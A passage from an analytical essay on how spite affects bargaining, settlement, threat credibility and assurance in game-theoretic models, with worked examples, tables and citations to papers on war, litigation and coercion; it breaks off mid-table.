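Subtracting α·c_B from A's conflict cost gives A's net cost, which must then be divided by 1 + α to find A's minimum. In the base example, the minimum is 0.6 − (0.1 − 0.2α)/(1 + α). Leaving out the division can make the result too low or too high. At α = 0.2 it gives 0.54 instead of 0.55, and at α = 1 it gives 0.7 instead of 0.65. Once α exceeds 1.5, it wrongly rules out every settlement, although the true minimum stays below 0.8 however large α becomes. The two calculations agree only at α = 0.5, where A's net cost is zero.

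Guha's game of alternating offers over a pie shows the same correction. If each round of delay halves the value of the pie and neither player is malicious, the first proposer gets two thirds. If the other player gains κ = 0.25 from every round in which the proposer has nothing, the proposer's share falls to one third. If that player also enjoys reducing the proposer's share in the final split, κ/(1 + κ) replaces κ in the formula, and the proposer keeps 0.4. Each extra bit of pie is now worth more to the malicious player, so a smaller extra share makes up for the pleasure of delay.

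Another mistake is to count spite in the value of the fight but not in the value of the settlement. With α at 0.5, the fight is worth 0.4 to A, but a share of 0.4 is worth only 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1. Comparing the value of the fight with the share x alone would wrongly suggest that A would settle for 0.4, less than the 0.5 it wanted without spite, and that spite therefore makes A more accommodating.

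Something like this seems to have happened in *Spite in Litigation* (Mill and Stäbler, 2023). Mill and Stäbler model spite as a concern with final payoffs, as the working form does, and assume both parties are equally spiteful. Spite then affects settlement in two opposing ways. The party with the weaker case has more to fear from a trial, because its opponent would probably win, but it also resents the larger share its opponent would get by settling. They find that these effects cancel under the English rule, where the loser pays both sides' legal costs, but that spite makes the weaker party ask for less under the American rule, where each side pays its own.

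Mill and Stäbler's formula for the American rule, however, results from leaving spite out of the settlement. For a prize of 10, a plaintiff with a 30% chance and a spite weight of 0.5, it gives the plaintiff 2. With the utilities they state, an equal division of the gains from settling gives the plaintiff 3, the same as without spite. At a spite weight of 0.9, their formula gives the plaintiff 1.2, which the plaintiff would like less than going to trial. So the effects of spite cancel under both rules, just as equal spite leaves the midpoint of the range at 0.65 in the base example.

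Finally, a deal can still exist when A does not mind fighting. In the base example, A's pleasure in B's losses makes up for its own losses at α = 0.5, yet two thirds of the range remains. Clifton treats a conflict that isn't costly for at least one agent as one in which no outcome is better for everyone. This follows if "not costly" means that no settlement B could accept would be an improvement for A, but not if it means only that A's pleasure covers its losses. Clifton's own illustration is pure spite, an agent that behaves as though its only aim were to minimise the other's utility. Such an A would refuse any settlement that left B with more than the 0.2 it could expect from fighting, and B would refuse any that left it with less. The range would then shrink to the single point x = 0.8, where neither side gains anything by settling.

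## How much spite makes settlement impossible

The bargaining range has width (1 − αβ)·C/((1 + α)(1 + β)). Every factor except 1 − αβ is always positive, so if the two sides can divide the prize as finely as they like, some division suits both as long as the product of their spite weights, αβ, is below 1. At αβ = 1 the range shrinks to a single point, where both are indifferent between settling and fighting. Above 1, no division suits both sides.

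The table shows this for the base example, in which p = 0.6, c_A = 0.1 and c_B = 0.2. A negative width means A's minimum is above B's maximum.

| α | β | αβ | A's minimum | B's maximum | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.773 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

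The conflict costs do not affect the threshold because each side insists on a fraction of what peace saves, α/(1 + α) for A and β/(1 + β) for B. With weights of 2 and 0.5, A wants two thirds of the saving and B wants one third, so their demands use up the whole saving, however large it is. With weights of 2 and 1, they want two thirds and a half, which add up to more than the whole saving.

### Exactly opposed interests

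When αβ = 1, β equals 1/α, and B's utility is

U_B = m_B − m_A/α = −(m_A − α·m_B)/α = −U_A/α

Whatever raises A's utility lowers B's, so the two have no common interest even in avoiding a flood. Game theorists call this zero-sum. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model by Morgan and Steiglitz in which each player subtracts a fraction of the opponent's payoff from its own. When that fraction reaches 1, two players who make the same choice both score zero, and otherwise one player's gain is the other's loss.

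When αβ = 1, both sides behave as purely spiteful agents would, even if neither is indifferent to its own resources. This happens, for example, if each would pay a dollar to cost the other a dollar, or if one would pay two dollars to do so and the other 50 cents. So although Clifton places pure spite at the extreme end of a spectrum, less extreme preferences can produce the same behavior when both sides are spiteful than when only one is.

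Above the threshold, some losses please both sides. Suppose A loses a and B loses b. A is pleased if α·b is greater than a, and B is pleased if β·a is greater than b. Both conditions hold when a/b lies between 1/β and α, which is possible only if αβ is above 1. For example, if both weights are 2 and each side loses one unit, each side's loss of 1 is outweighed by 2 units of satisfaction from the other's loss.

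In the base example with the same weights, a settlement at 0.65 is worth 0.65 − 2 × 0.35 = −0.05 to A, while the fight is worth 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1. For B, the settlement is worth −0.95 and the fight −0.8. Both would rather fight, even though they know it will leave them poorer than settling.

Above the threshold, higher conflict costs move the two sides' demands further apart, whereas below it they widen the range of possible settlements. With both weights at 2, the gap between the demands is C/3, so doubling both sides' costs in the base example would raise it from 0.1 to 0.2. A more destructive weapon can therefore help keep the peace between mildly spiteful states, but it gives two states past the threshold more reason to fight.

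The closest published counterpart is in *Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023), which uses the recursive form and interprets its condition, ab < 1, as a limit on reciprocal feeling. Under this condition, one person may hate the other intensely, but they cannot both be too spiteful. In the working form, by contrast, the utilities stay well defined when ab is above 1, but no settlement is possible.

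Heifetz and colleagues also consider a planner who adds up the two people's satisfaction, and this helps explain the bargaining threshold. Suppose a mediator weights A's utility by w_A and B's by w_B. In the working form, the total then weights A's resources by w_A − β·w_B and B's by w_B − α·w_A. Both of these weights are positive only if w_A/w_B lies between β and 1/α. When both spite weights are 0.5, the ratio can be anything between 0.5 and 2. When both are 0.9, it must lie between 0.9 and 1.11, and at αβ = 1 no ratio works. When αβ is above 1, any mediator who tried to satisfy both sides would want to waste the resources of at least one of them.

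### When only one side is spiteful

If B has no spite, αβ is zero, so a settlement range remains however large α becomes. In the base example, the range is 0.03 at α = 9 and 0.003 at α = 99. When α is large, A demands nearly all of what peace saves, and B accepts the remainder because it is still better than fighting.

This assumes that B has enough to give. The formula for A's minimum can produce a share greater than 1, and a division of the prize cannot give A more than the whole. Setting A's minimum equal to 1 gives

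p − (c_A − α·c_B)/(1 + α) = 1

Multiplying by 1 + α and collecting the terms in α gives α(p + c_B − 1) = 1 − p + c_A. If p + c_B is greater than 1, A therefore refuses every division once

α > (1 − p + c_A)/(p + c_B − 1)

When p + c_B > 1, B's conflict cost is greater than its expected winnings, so B expects a negative payoff from fighting and would give up the whole prize to avoid it. But that settlement leaves B with a payoff of zero, and a sufficiently spiteful A would rather B's payoff be negative.

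Suppose the fight costs B 0.7 instead of 0.2. Fighting then leaves A with 0.5 and B with 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. If B surrenders the whole prize, A is 0.5 better off than after a fight and B is 0.3 better off. A accepts only if 0.5 is at least 0.3α, so α can be at most 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. At α = 2, the whole prize is worth 1 to A and the fight is worth 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1, so A prefers to fight.

B's own spite can lower this threshold further. If β is above 0.6, αβ reaches 1 before α reaches 1.67, so settlement becomes impossible at a lower α. If β is below 0.6, the size of the prize sets the limit.

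### Buying peace with a loss

At α = 2, B can still satisfy A if the terms may go beyond the prize. B could hand over the prize and pay A another 0.033 from its other resources. Instead of paying, it could hand over the prize and burn 0.05 of its own property. A would gain no resources from the burning, but B's loss would be worth 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 to A, enough to close the gap between 1 and 1.1. B would then finish at −0.05 instead of −0.3.

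The same device works for any α if B has no spite. Suppose that B gives A a share p and destroys c_B of its own wealth. B is then as badly off as it would expect to be after a fight, so A gets the same satisfaction from B's position and also saves c_A. A therefore strictly prefers this deal to fighting. A would still prefer it if B destroyed slightly less, and then B would also be better off than if they fought.

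If B is also spiteful, A's saving is as bad for B as losing β·c_A, so B will settle only if it can destroy at least that much less. A will accept a reduction of at most c_A/α. Both will accept some reduction if β·c_A ≤ c_A/α, which simplifies to αβ ≤ 1.

So the threshold of 1.67 applies only to agreements that simply divide the prize. If B can also offer to take losses of its own, only the αβ = 1 threshold remains. A claim that settlement is infeasible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which terms the two sides can offer.

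Some of these losses would be hard to write into an agreement. The fight would destroy something B has besides the prize, but that may be lives, which a state can hardly offer in a settlement. A would also need to see that B had really borne the loss, as when a state lets inspectors watch it demolish a fortress. B would need some assurance that A would not return with a second demand.

If a settlement can include destroying wealth, the two sides can reach an agreement even when αβ > 1, but it does more damage than the fight would have. For example, if both weights are 2, both sides gain from an agreement that each burn one unit of their own wealth, and they gain again from each further unit. Real preferences are unlikely to stay linear that far.

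### How much room a deal needs

A range of acceptable divisions may be too narrow to contain one that the states can actually make. Suppose two states must divide a territory along existing district lines, and each district holds a tenth of the territory's value. A range at least 0.1 wide is certain to contain a possible border, but a narrower one may fall between two. With both spite weights at 0.6, the range in the base example runs from 0.6125 to 0.6875. It contains no multiple of 0.1, so the states fight.

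Let g be the width that a deal needs. When the two sides are equally spiteful, the condition is C(1 − α)/(1 + α) ≥ g. Multiplying out gives C − g ≥ α(C + g), and therefore

α ≤ (C − g)/(C + g)

With C = 0.3 and g = 0.1, the limit is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, half the limit for a perfectly divisible prize. When only A is spiteful, the condition C/(1 + α) ≥ g gives α ≤ C/g − 1, so the limit is 2 with the same values. One-sided spite can therefore prevent a settlement if the settlement range must have a minimum width.

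| Width a deal needs (g) | Highest α if both are equally spiteful | Highest α if only A is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1 | no limit |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

If the conflict costs C were 0.6 instead of 0.3, two equally spiteful sides who needed a settlement range of 0.1 could settle with spite weights up to 0.71. Moderate spite is therefore most likely to prevent settlement when conflict costs are low.

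If lawyers, inspectors and border posts cost S in total, peace saves only C − S, which replaces C in the width formula. Unlike a minimum width, this cost alone leaves the threshold for a perfectly divisible prize at αβ = 1, as long as S is less than C. But if the deal also needs a range 0.1 wide, an S of 0.1 lowers the limit for equal spite from 0.5 to 0.33.

*How to win by concession and avoid unproductive conflict* (2009) reports a theorem by the economists Jack Hirshleifer, Michele Boldrin and David Levine. Two sides with the same beliefs and equal patience can always avoid conflict through a series of small concessions, provided the prize comes in small enough pieces. In the simpler one-step bargain between A and B, the pieces must be smaller when there is spite. Pieces of 0.3 are small enough in the base example without spite, but the two sides may need pieces as small as 0.033 when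 both weights are 0.8.

### Prizes that cannot be divided

Suppose the whole prize must go to one side in the example where fighting costs B 0.7. Giving it to A leaves A 0.5 better off than fighting and B 0.3 better off. A agrees if α is at most 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, and B agrees if β is at most 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Each side now has its own limit, so if α is 1 and β is 0.7, B refuses to give up the prize even though the product is below 1. If A could take the prize and pay B 0.05, they would settle, because A's share would then be 0.95, which is within their range of 0.9 to 0.97.

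In the base example, even without spite, awarding the whole prize to one side would not satisfy both. Powell's remedy is to draw lots with the same odds as the war, but this may not satisfy a spiteful A. In the working form, a chance q of the whole prize is worth the same as a certain share q. Once α exceeds 0.5, A would rather fight than accept a share of 0.6, so it would also rather fight than accept a lottery with a 0.6 chance of winning the whole prize.

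Better odds can make A willing to accept a draw again, because the range of acceptable odds is the same as the range of acceptable shares. If α is 1 and B has no spite, both sides will accept any draw that gives A a chance of winning between 0.65 and 0.8. A fair way to draw lots therefore restores the threshold of αβ = 1.

But spite makes it harder to hold the loser of a draw to the result. If A loses and then fights anyway, its utility rises by (1 + α)p − c_A + α·c_B. This gain is 0.5 without spite, 0.9 at α = 0.5 and 1.3 at α = 1. To deter A from fighting, the penalty for breaking the agreement would have to lower A's utility by at least as much as the gain, which at α = 1 is more than the whole prize is worth.

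### Attitudes to risk

A taste for gambling can eliminate the range of settlements both sides would accept, even without spite. The lecture notes *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* work through a case in which A has a 0.4 chance of winning and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.2. A share x is worth x^ρ to the side that gets it, and a ρ above 1 means the side likes to gamble. The acceptable range for A's share is 0.2 to 0.6 at ρ = 1 and about 0.34 to 0.46 at ρ = 1.5. At ρ = 2 there is no acceptable share, because A wants at least 0.45 and B will concede no more than 0.37.

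*A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager, 2016) provides some evidence that political leaders have a reason to gamble. American adults rated a president after a hypothetical dispute with Russia over Arctic territory, with the way the dispute ended and each country's share of the territory varied at random. Many respondents saw a much larger difference between 30% and 50% of the territory than between nothing and 30%. A president who wanted to be popular would therefore prefer some gambles to a certain share below half, and if war did little enough damage, there might be no settlement that both leaders preferred to it. Gottfried and Trager attribute the pattern to ideas of fairness, so it doesn't require anyone to be spiteful. The survey also measures only what voters reward, and leaders care about other things too.

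Spite makes the gamble larger, since it widens the gap between winning and losing to 1 + α. As a rough illustration, suppose that A values a gamble at its average utility plus θ times its variance. The variance of the fight is (1 + α)²·p(1 − p). Dividing by 1 + α, as before, shows that A's minimum share rises by

θ(1 + α)·p(1 − p)

With θ = 0.25 in the base example, this is 0.06(1 + α). If B has neither spite nor a taste for gambling, the range closes when 0.3/(1 + α) = 0.06(1 + α), so (1 + α)² = 5 and α is about 1.24. Spite on one side can therefore close the range when combined with a taste for gambling, though it could never do so alone. If both sides like to gamble this much and are equally spiteful, the threshold falls from 1 to about 0.31.

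Caution has the opposite effect. With θ at −0.25 for both sides and both spite weights at 1, A would accept as little as 0.53 and B would concede as much as 0.77. Their interests are exactly opposed when the outcome is certain, but both dislike the uncertainty of a fight, so settlement is still possible beyond the usual threshold.

Powell applies the argument about drawing lots to gamblers too, since a draw gives them their gamble without the destruction. For spiteful gamblers, the draw needs an added payment. Suppose A gets a 0.6 chance of the prize, as in the war, and B also pays A an amount t whoever wins. Whether A wins or loses, its utility is then higher by (1 + α)t + c_A − α·c_B than with the same result in the war. A therefore prefers the draw whenever this amount is positive, whatever its attitude to risk. The same reasoning applies to B, and a payment that suits both exists as long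 as αβ is no more than 1. If α is 1 and β is 0, A needs at least 0.05 and B will pay up to 0.2.

### Why spiteful traders may not trade

One-sided spite can also stop a trade that would benefit both sides. *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (Lombardi and Tonin, 2018) studies a market with two goods, say grain and cloth. Two traders own four units of grain each, and two others own four units of cloth each. Each trader decides how much to offer, and the price is the ratio of the total offers.

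In one of their examples, the cloth owners have no spite, but each grain owner subtracts half of each cloth owner's utility from its own. In the only equilibrium, nobody trades. The first-order condition for a best offer requires the gain from offering slightly more grain to balance the loss. This condition fails because each additional unit of grain makes the cloth owners better off, and the grain owners mind this more than they value the cloth.

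The point at which trade stops is easy to find if traders on the same side make equal offers. Let each grain owner offer a, let each cloth owner offer b, and let s be the grain owners' spite weight. In this example a cloth owner's best offer is b = √a/4. Putting that into the grain owner's condition gives

(1/8 − s/2)/√a = 2/3

The left side is positive only if s is below 1/4, so a weight of 1/2 is well past the limit.

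This is consistent with the bargaining model, where one-sided spite never closes the range of a freely divisible prize, because a trade that all four prefer still exists at s = 1/2. Suppose each grain owner gives up 0.25 of grain for 0.4 of cloth. In the example's utilities, each grain owner gains 0.233 from the goods and each cloth owner gains 0.1. Spite toward the two cloth owners reduces each grain owner's gain by half of their combined 0.2, which leaves 0.133. The market cannot produce this trade because the traders choose only how much to offer and cannot make their offers depend on the price.

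Spite between rivals on the same side can also prevent trade, but for a different reason. In another of Lombardi and Tonin's examples, one grain owner is spiteful towards the other. Only one set of offers satisfies every trader's first-order condition, but the spiteful trader's payoff function is not concave, and its offer in that set gives it the lowest payoff instead of the highest. Again, the only equilibrium has no trade.

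These examples have four traders, each large enough to affect the price. Lombardi and Tonin note that a continuum of traders gives the same result as a competitive market, where earlier work found that people with such preferences behave as if they did not have them. Each of these traders is too small to affect anyone else's payoff, so they cannot act on their spite.

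## When spite makes a threat worth carrying out

Spite leaves less room for a settlement, but it can also win concessions for a spiteful side by making its threats believable. In the base example, A's threat to fight is believable even without spite, because A can expect 0.5 from fighting and gets nothing if it backs down. Many other threats are harder to believe, because carrying them out would leave the threatener worse off than doing nothing.

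Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguishes threats that a party would want to carry out from threats that it would not. A state that threatens to fight if attacked is only announcing what it would want to do anyway. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents, or a driver who threatens to ram any car that won't give way, would gain nothing by going through with it, before or after the other side refuses. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter Schelling published in 1966, gives a Cold War example. Nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but Schelling had heard Frenchmen doubt whether they would defend France.

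According to Schelling, a threatener can try to get around the problem by bluffing about how much it would lose, staking its reputation, signing a contract with a third party, or handing the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. It can also pretend to want revenge so badly that it would accept the damage, though Schelling thought this option "most readily available to the truly revengeful". With a spite weight, we can work out how revengeful the threatener has to be.

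### The credibility threshold

Suppose that A demands something of B and threatens a harm h, which would cost A an amount k to inflict. Both amounts are in the same unit of money, and for now A cannot choose a larger or smaller harm. Once B has refused, A can back down, which leaves both payoffs as they are, or carry out the threat, which lowers A's payoff by k and B's by h. In the working form, U_A = m_A − α·m_B, carrying out the threat changes A's utility by

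−k − α(−h) = αh − k

Without spite this is −k, a pure loss. A spiteful A is willing to carry out the threat if αh − k is at least zero, which means

α ≥ k/h

If h is 10 and k is 2, the threshold is 0.2, so the threat is credible if A would pay 20 cents to make B lose a dollar. If only A is spiteful, this much spite leaves five sixths of the bargaining range. No range closes until αβ reaches 1. So an agent can be spiteful enough to make credible a threat that would hurt it to carry out, and still be easy to settle with.

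A needs hardly any spite to carry out a threat that costs it very little. If A can burn down a barn worth 10 at a cost of 0.1 to itself, a spite weight of 0.01 is enough. At the other extreme, Schelling mentions a threat to smash an old car with a new one. If that would cost the threatener 5 and the target 1, the threatener would need a spite weight of 5.

The size of the demand does not appear in the threshold, because B has already refused by the time A has to decide. The demand does affect whether B gives in. Suppose A wants a payment t. If B pays, B loses t and A gains t, which lowers B's utility by (1 + β)t. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, B's utility falls by h − β·k, since a spiteful B takes some comfort in what the harm costs A. B therefore pays at most

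(h − β·k)/(1 + β)

A payment t is worth (1 + α)t to A, because A also enjoys B's loss of the money. The least that A will take instead of carrying out the threat is therefore

(αh − k)/(1 + α)

When α and β are both 0.5, B will pay up to (10 − 1)/1.5 = 6 and A will accept no less than (5 − 2)/1.5 = 2.

| α | A's gain from carrying out the threat | Least A will take instead | Most B will pay if β = 0 | Most B will pay if β = 0.5 |
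|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | Threat not credible | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 18 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

If A's spite is below the threshold, B pays nothing because it expects A to back down. At the threshold, the most that B will pay jumps to its full value, and further spite does not raise it. If A can make one final demand, it therefore gains nothing from spite beyond the threshold. Extra spite helps A only if B makes the final offer, because B must then offer at least A's minimum.

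Subtracting A's minimum from B's maximum gives

(1 − αβ)(h + k)/((1 + α)(1 + β))

which is the width of the bargaining range with h + k in place of C. Carrying out the threat amounts to a fight in which nobody wins a prize. In the last row of the table, with β at 0.5, αβ is 1 and both limits are 6. With any more spite on either side, A would rather inflict the harm than take any sum that B would pay.

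### Lawsuits that cost more than they can win

Schelling's examples of threats include a threat to sue "expensively for small damages". Lawyers and economists say that such a suit has negative expected value. If the plaintiff expects damages of J and the trial costs the two parties c_P and c_D, a trial leaves the plaintiff worse off by c_P − J and the defendant worse off by J + c_D. These amounts take the place of k and h, so a plaintiff with a malice weight of μ will go to trial if

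μ ≥ (c_P − J)/(J + c_D)

Guha and Lavie give a malicious plaintiff a trial payoff of J(1 + μ) + μ·c_D − c_P, which is at least zero under exactly the same condition. They do not derive the threshold, because every plaintiff in their model expects damages that at least cover its own trial costs.

Suppose that J is 20, c_P is 30 and c_D is 20. A plaintiff without malice would lose 10 by going to trial, so the defendant can ignore the claim. A plaintiff with a malice of at least 10/40 = 0.25 would go to trial. If μ is 0.5, the trial is worth 10 to the plaintiff, who will settle for no less than 10/1.5, or about 6.7. A defendant without malice would pay up to 40, twice the expected award.

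The threshold is lower when the defence is expensive. If the defendant's costs were 80 instead of 20, a malice of 0.1 would be enough. The threshold rises as the claim gets weaker, and for a baseless claim, with J at zero and the original costs, it is 30/20 = 1.5.

A plaintiff who persists with such a case may still have no malice. If the plaintiff has already spent 10 of the 30 the case costs, continuing costs 20 and brings an expected 20, so an ordinary plaintiff has no reason to drop it. The plaintiff may also hope to frighten later opponents. However, there is some experimental evidence for malice. Guha and Lavie cite work by Deck and colleagues (2024) in which malice helps explain why plaintiffs took losing cases to trial after defendants refused their offers.

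### Why the target may still refuse

A's minimum of 2 in the earlier example assumes that A must choose between taking the payment and inflicting the harm. If A can still inflict the harm after B pays, the payment does not affect that decision, because A keeps the money either way. Harming B still changes A's utility by αh − k. If α is 0.5, A gains 3 by harming B whether or not B pays. B would lose 10 from the harm in both cases, so it has no reason to pay.

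The inequality that makes the threat credible therefore also makes the promise of restraint worthless. B can trust a self-interested A to stop but has no reason to fear it. *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (Myerson, 2018) makes the general point that a threat's value is proportional to the chance that the threatener would punish defiance minus the chance that it would punish good behaviour. For a self-interested A both chances are 0, and for an A with fixed spite above the threshold both are 1. If the chances were 0.9 and 0.3, a B with a spite weight of 0.5 would pay up to 0.6 × 6 = 3.6.

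Political scientists call the missing element assurance, the target's reason to believe that it will be spared if it complies. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, describes it as an understudied commitment problem. According to Pauly's later book, *The Art of Coercion*, estimates of how often American threats have succeeded range from 18% to 31%, although few targets can have doubted American strength. Pauly argues there that theorists took assurance for granted because punishing also hurts the coercer, who should have no wish to do it after getting its way. Spite removes that reason, since above the threshold A no longer loses on balance by punishing.

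Most of Pauly's explanations for punishment after compliance do not involve spite. A coercer may have several demands and keep punishing over those that remain. It may lose control of its allies or its legislature, or learn something from a concession that leads it to ask for more. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with weapons inspectors or sanctions without them. Punishing after compliance can also warn others. In 1975 Henry Kissinger wanted air strikes on Cambodia even after it had released the crew of an American ship, so that other governments would take note. An observer who saw only the strikes might mistake them for spite.

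Kydd and McManus, in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, find that threats are widely useful, while assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. But when A's spite is fixed and above the threshold, and A keeps the power to harm B, every demand needs an assurance, no matter how small the demand is or how secure B otherwise is.

If α is 0.5 and A could have harmed B at any time, A would also have gained 3 by doing so before it made any demand. A may have waited because it hoped for a payment that it values more than the harm, or because it fears the police. If B can rule out such explanations, the years without an attack are evidence that α is below 0.2, and B can reasonably treat the threat as a bluff.

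### What can restore assurance

The most direct solution is for A's spite to depend on what B does. Suppose A's weight is 0.5 if B refuses but 0.1 if B complies. A then gains 3 by harming B after a refusal and loses 1 by harming B after compliance. Vengefulness, which Macé and colleagues count as one kind of spite, can support this conditional threat, but a general wish to harm others cannot.

In Levine's formula, A's effective weight is (α + r·β)/(1 + r), so B's refusal to pay might raise it enough to make A's threat worth carrying out. Suppose α is 0.1 and r is 0.5. If B seems to have no spite, A's effective weight is 0.1/1.5, or about 0.07. If a refusal convinces A that B's weight is 0.6, A's effective weight rises to 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27, which is above the threshold of 0.2. A refusal can be evidence of spite because the more spiteful B is, the less it will pay.

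This works only if A was not already hostile. Pauly mentions a footnote in which Schelling observed that his children defied him when they could see that he was "mad already". Two states with a long history of grievances, or two neighbours with several quarrels at once, may be in the same position. If A also resents B over something the demand doesn't cover, compliance may leave α above 0.2.

A's vengefulness assures B that A will not punish compliance, but A may still come back with another demand. Suppose B expects A to return later and demand 6, the most B would ever pay. Paying 1 now would then leave B worse off than refusing now and suffering the harm once.

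Compliance can also remove A's ability or wish to do harm. For example, if a settlement extinguishes the legal claim, even a very malicious plaintiff has nothing left to take to trial. More generally, compliance is safe if it raises the ratio of A's cost to the harm, k/h, above α. If α is 0.5 and moving a business out of town reduces the damage A could do from 10 to 3, A would gain only 1.5 from the damage, less than the cost of 2 to inflict it.

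Some concessions instead make an attack more attractive by lowering its cost to the attacker. Pauly notes that when Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it also gave up its border fortifications. In the example, a concession that lowered A's cost from 2 to 0.5 would lower the spite threshold for attacking from 0.2 to 0.05, so even a mildly spiteful A would have reason to attack afterwards.

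If A keeps the means to do harm, an outside authority might hold it to a promise with a fine. Klumpp and Mialon's results on deterring hateful agents show that the fine must at least equal what the agent would gain in resources plus α times the harm to the victim. A loses k in resources by doing harm h, so the fine must be at least αh − k, which grows without limit as α rises.

Klumpp and Mialon also consider paying the victim. If someone else compensates B, A's satisfaction shrinks with B's loss, and a payment of h − k/α is enough to deter A. This is less than h, however spiteful A is. The required payment is smallest when A itself must pay B, because A then loses the money and also dislikes seeing B receive it. That payment is (αh − k)/(1 + α), the same as the least A would accept in place of the harm.

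| α | Fine on A | Compensation to B from someone else | Payment from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 98 | 9.8 | 8.9 |

Klumpp and Mialon use the growing fine to explain why the United States turned from deterring terrorists to pre-empting them after the attacks of September 2001, and to justify heavier sentences for hate crimes. The last column suggests a way to secure a promise. If A leaves a deposit of 2 with a third party, to be paid to B if A breaks its word, an A with a spite weight of 0.5 has no reason to break it. Insurance can replace compensation, provided A doesn't resent the insurer as well. But no payment makes up for a death, and states often have no third party they both trust.

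Even a third party can come under pressure. In 2023, according to Pauly, Iran freed five American detainees in return for $6 billion of its own oil revenue, which Qatar was to oversee. Before Iran had used any of it, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money again.

Without an enforcer, the two sides may still sustain an arrangement if they expect to go on dealing with each other. Suppose that in every round B pays t and A then decides whether to harm B. If either breaks the arrangement, B never pays again and A inflicts the harm in every later round. Let δ be the value that A puts on a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now. By harming B after a payment, A gains αh − k at once but gives up (1 + α)t in every later round and gets only αh − k instead. A therefore keeps its word if

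αh − k ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)]·[(1 + α)t − (αh − k)]

which simplifies to

t ≥ (αh − k)/(δ(1 + α))

This is A's usual minimum divided by δ. With both spite weights at 0.5 and δ at 0.8, A needs at least 2.5 in each round, and B will pay up to 6. Both sides do better under this protection racket than under constant harm. It would break down if both knew which round was the last, because A would harm B in that round whether or not B paid. B would then refuse to pay, so A would have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

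A record of restraint may also reassure targets who have not dealt with A before. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) asked 1,028 Americans to advise on an imaginary crisis in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to disputed islands. They randomly varied which country was stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam. When China had kept the bargain, respondents were about 13% less willing to resist the demand. These respondents trusted China's assurances more, but found its threat no less credible. Greater Chinese power made the threat more credible and the assurances less credible, and the effect on the threat was about twice as large.

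The respondents were ordinary citizens who read a short scenario, and nothing in it suggested that China was spiteful. They might have discounted the same record if they had thought China wanted to hurt the United States as an end in itself. Still, the experiment suggests that a state can make its promises more believable without weakening its threats, which is impossible when the credibility of both depends on a single fixed spite weight.

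### Spite compared with reputation and commitment

Reputation can work in both directions. Let R be what A would lose in future dealings by backing down after a refusal, and T what it would lose by harming someone who had complied. A then carries out the threat if αh + R ≥ k and spares a compliant B if αh − k ≤ T. Both hold when

(k − R)/h ≤ α ≤ (k + T)/h

With no reputation at stake, only a weight of k/h meets both conditions, and A is then indifferent in either case. If R is 1 and T is 4, any weight from 0.1 to 0.6 will do. Some spite can therefore make up for a weak reputation for resolve, while a strong reputation for restraint can keep quite a spiteful agent in check. Myerson similarly requires that an agent gain more from keeping its word than it loses by carrying out both its threats and its promises, and adds that the most powerful states may find it harder to prove restraint than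 resolve.

Costly threats can be credible in a long conflict without any spite. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) models two states that bargain over many rounds and can fight after each rejected offer. Fighting brings them only costs, and neither has private information. They may still fight for a time before settling, because stopping early would lead to a much worse settlement for the state that stopped. This can happen only if both care a good deal about the future, and the model also has outcomes in which they agree at once. So a willingness to bear heavy costs is weak evidence of spite when the parties expect further bargaining.

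A binding commitment has an advantage over spite because A can make it apply only to refusals. A contract that makes A pay a third party 5 for failing to punish a refusal gives A a reason to punish refusals but not compliance. A contract can also support threats that would otherwise require an extreme spite weight, such as the threat to smash an old car with a new one.

Commitments are easier to undo than spite, however. Schelling notes that once a threat has failed, both sides want a way out, and that any loophole B can see beforehand makes the threat less credible. If A's spite is above the threshold, A doesn't want a way out, so B can't escape by arguing that it stopped just short of what A had forbidden, or by offering A an excuse to back down.

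Spite also weakens one of the target's best defences, acting before anyone can make a threat. Schelling describes police officers who carry numbered traffic tickets that nobody can erase. Once an officer has written down the licence number, before speaking to the driver, the officer can no longer give in. A driver who only wants to avoid the fine then has no reason to make a threat, but one with enough spite may harm the officer anyway.

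## How much damage a carried-out threat does

In the examples so far, A has threatened a fixed harm, such as burning down a particular barn. But A can often choose how much harm to do. A state can bomb one bridge or every bridge, and a litigant can hire one lawyer or ten. Spite then affects how much harm A does, as well as whether it does any.

### Choosing the severity

Suppose that a harm h costs A an amount k(h), and that each further unit of harm costs more than the last. Once B has refused, A chooses the h that maximises αh − k(h). Another unit of harm is worth α to A, so A continues until the next unit would cost more than α. If k(h) = h²/20, a small further unit costs h/10. Setting this equal to α gives

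h = 10α

| α | Harm to B | Cost to A | Total loss | A's net gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
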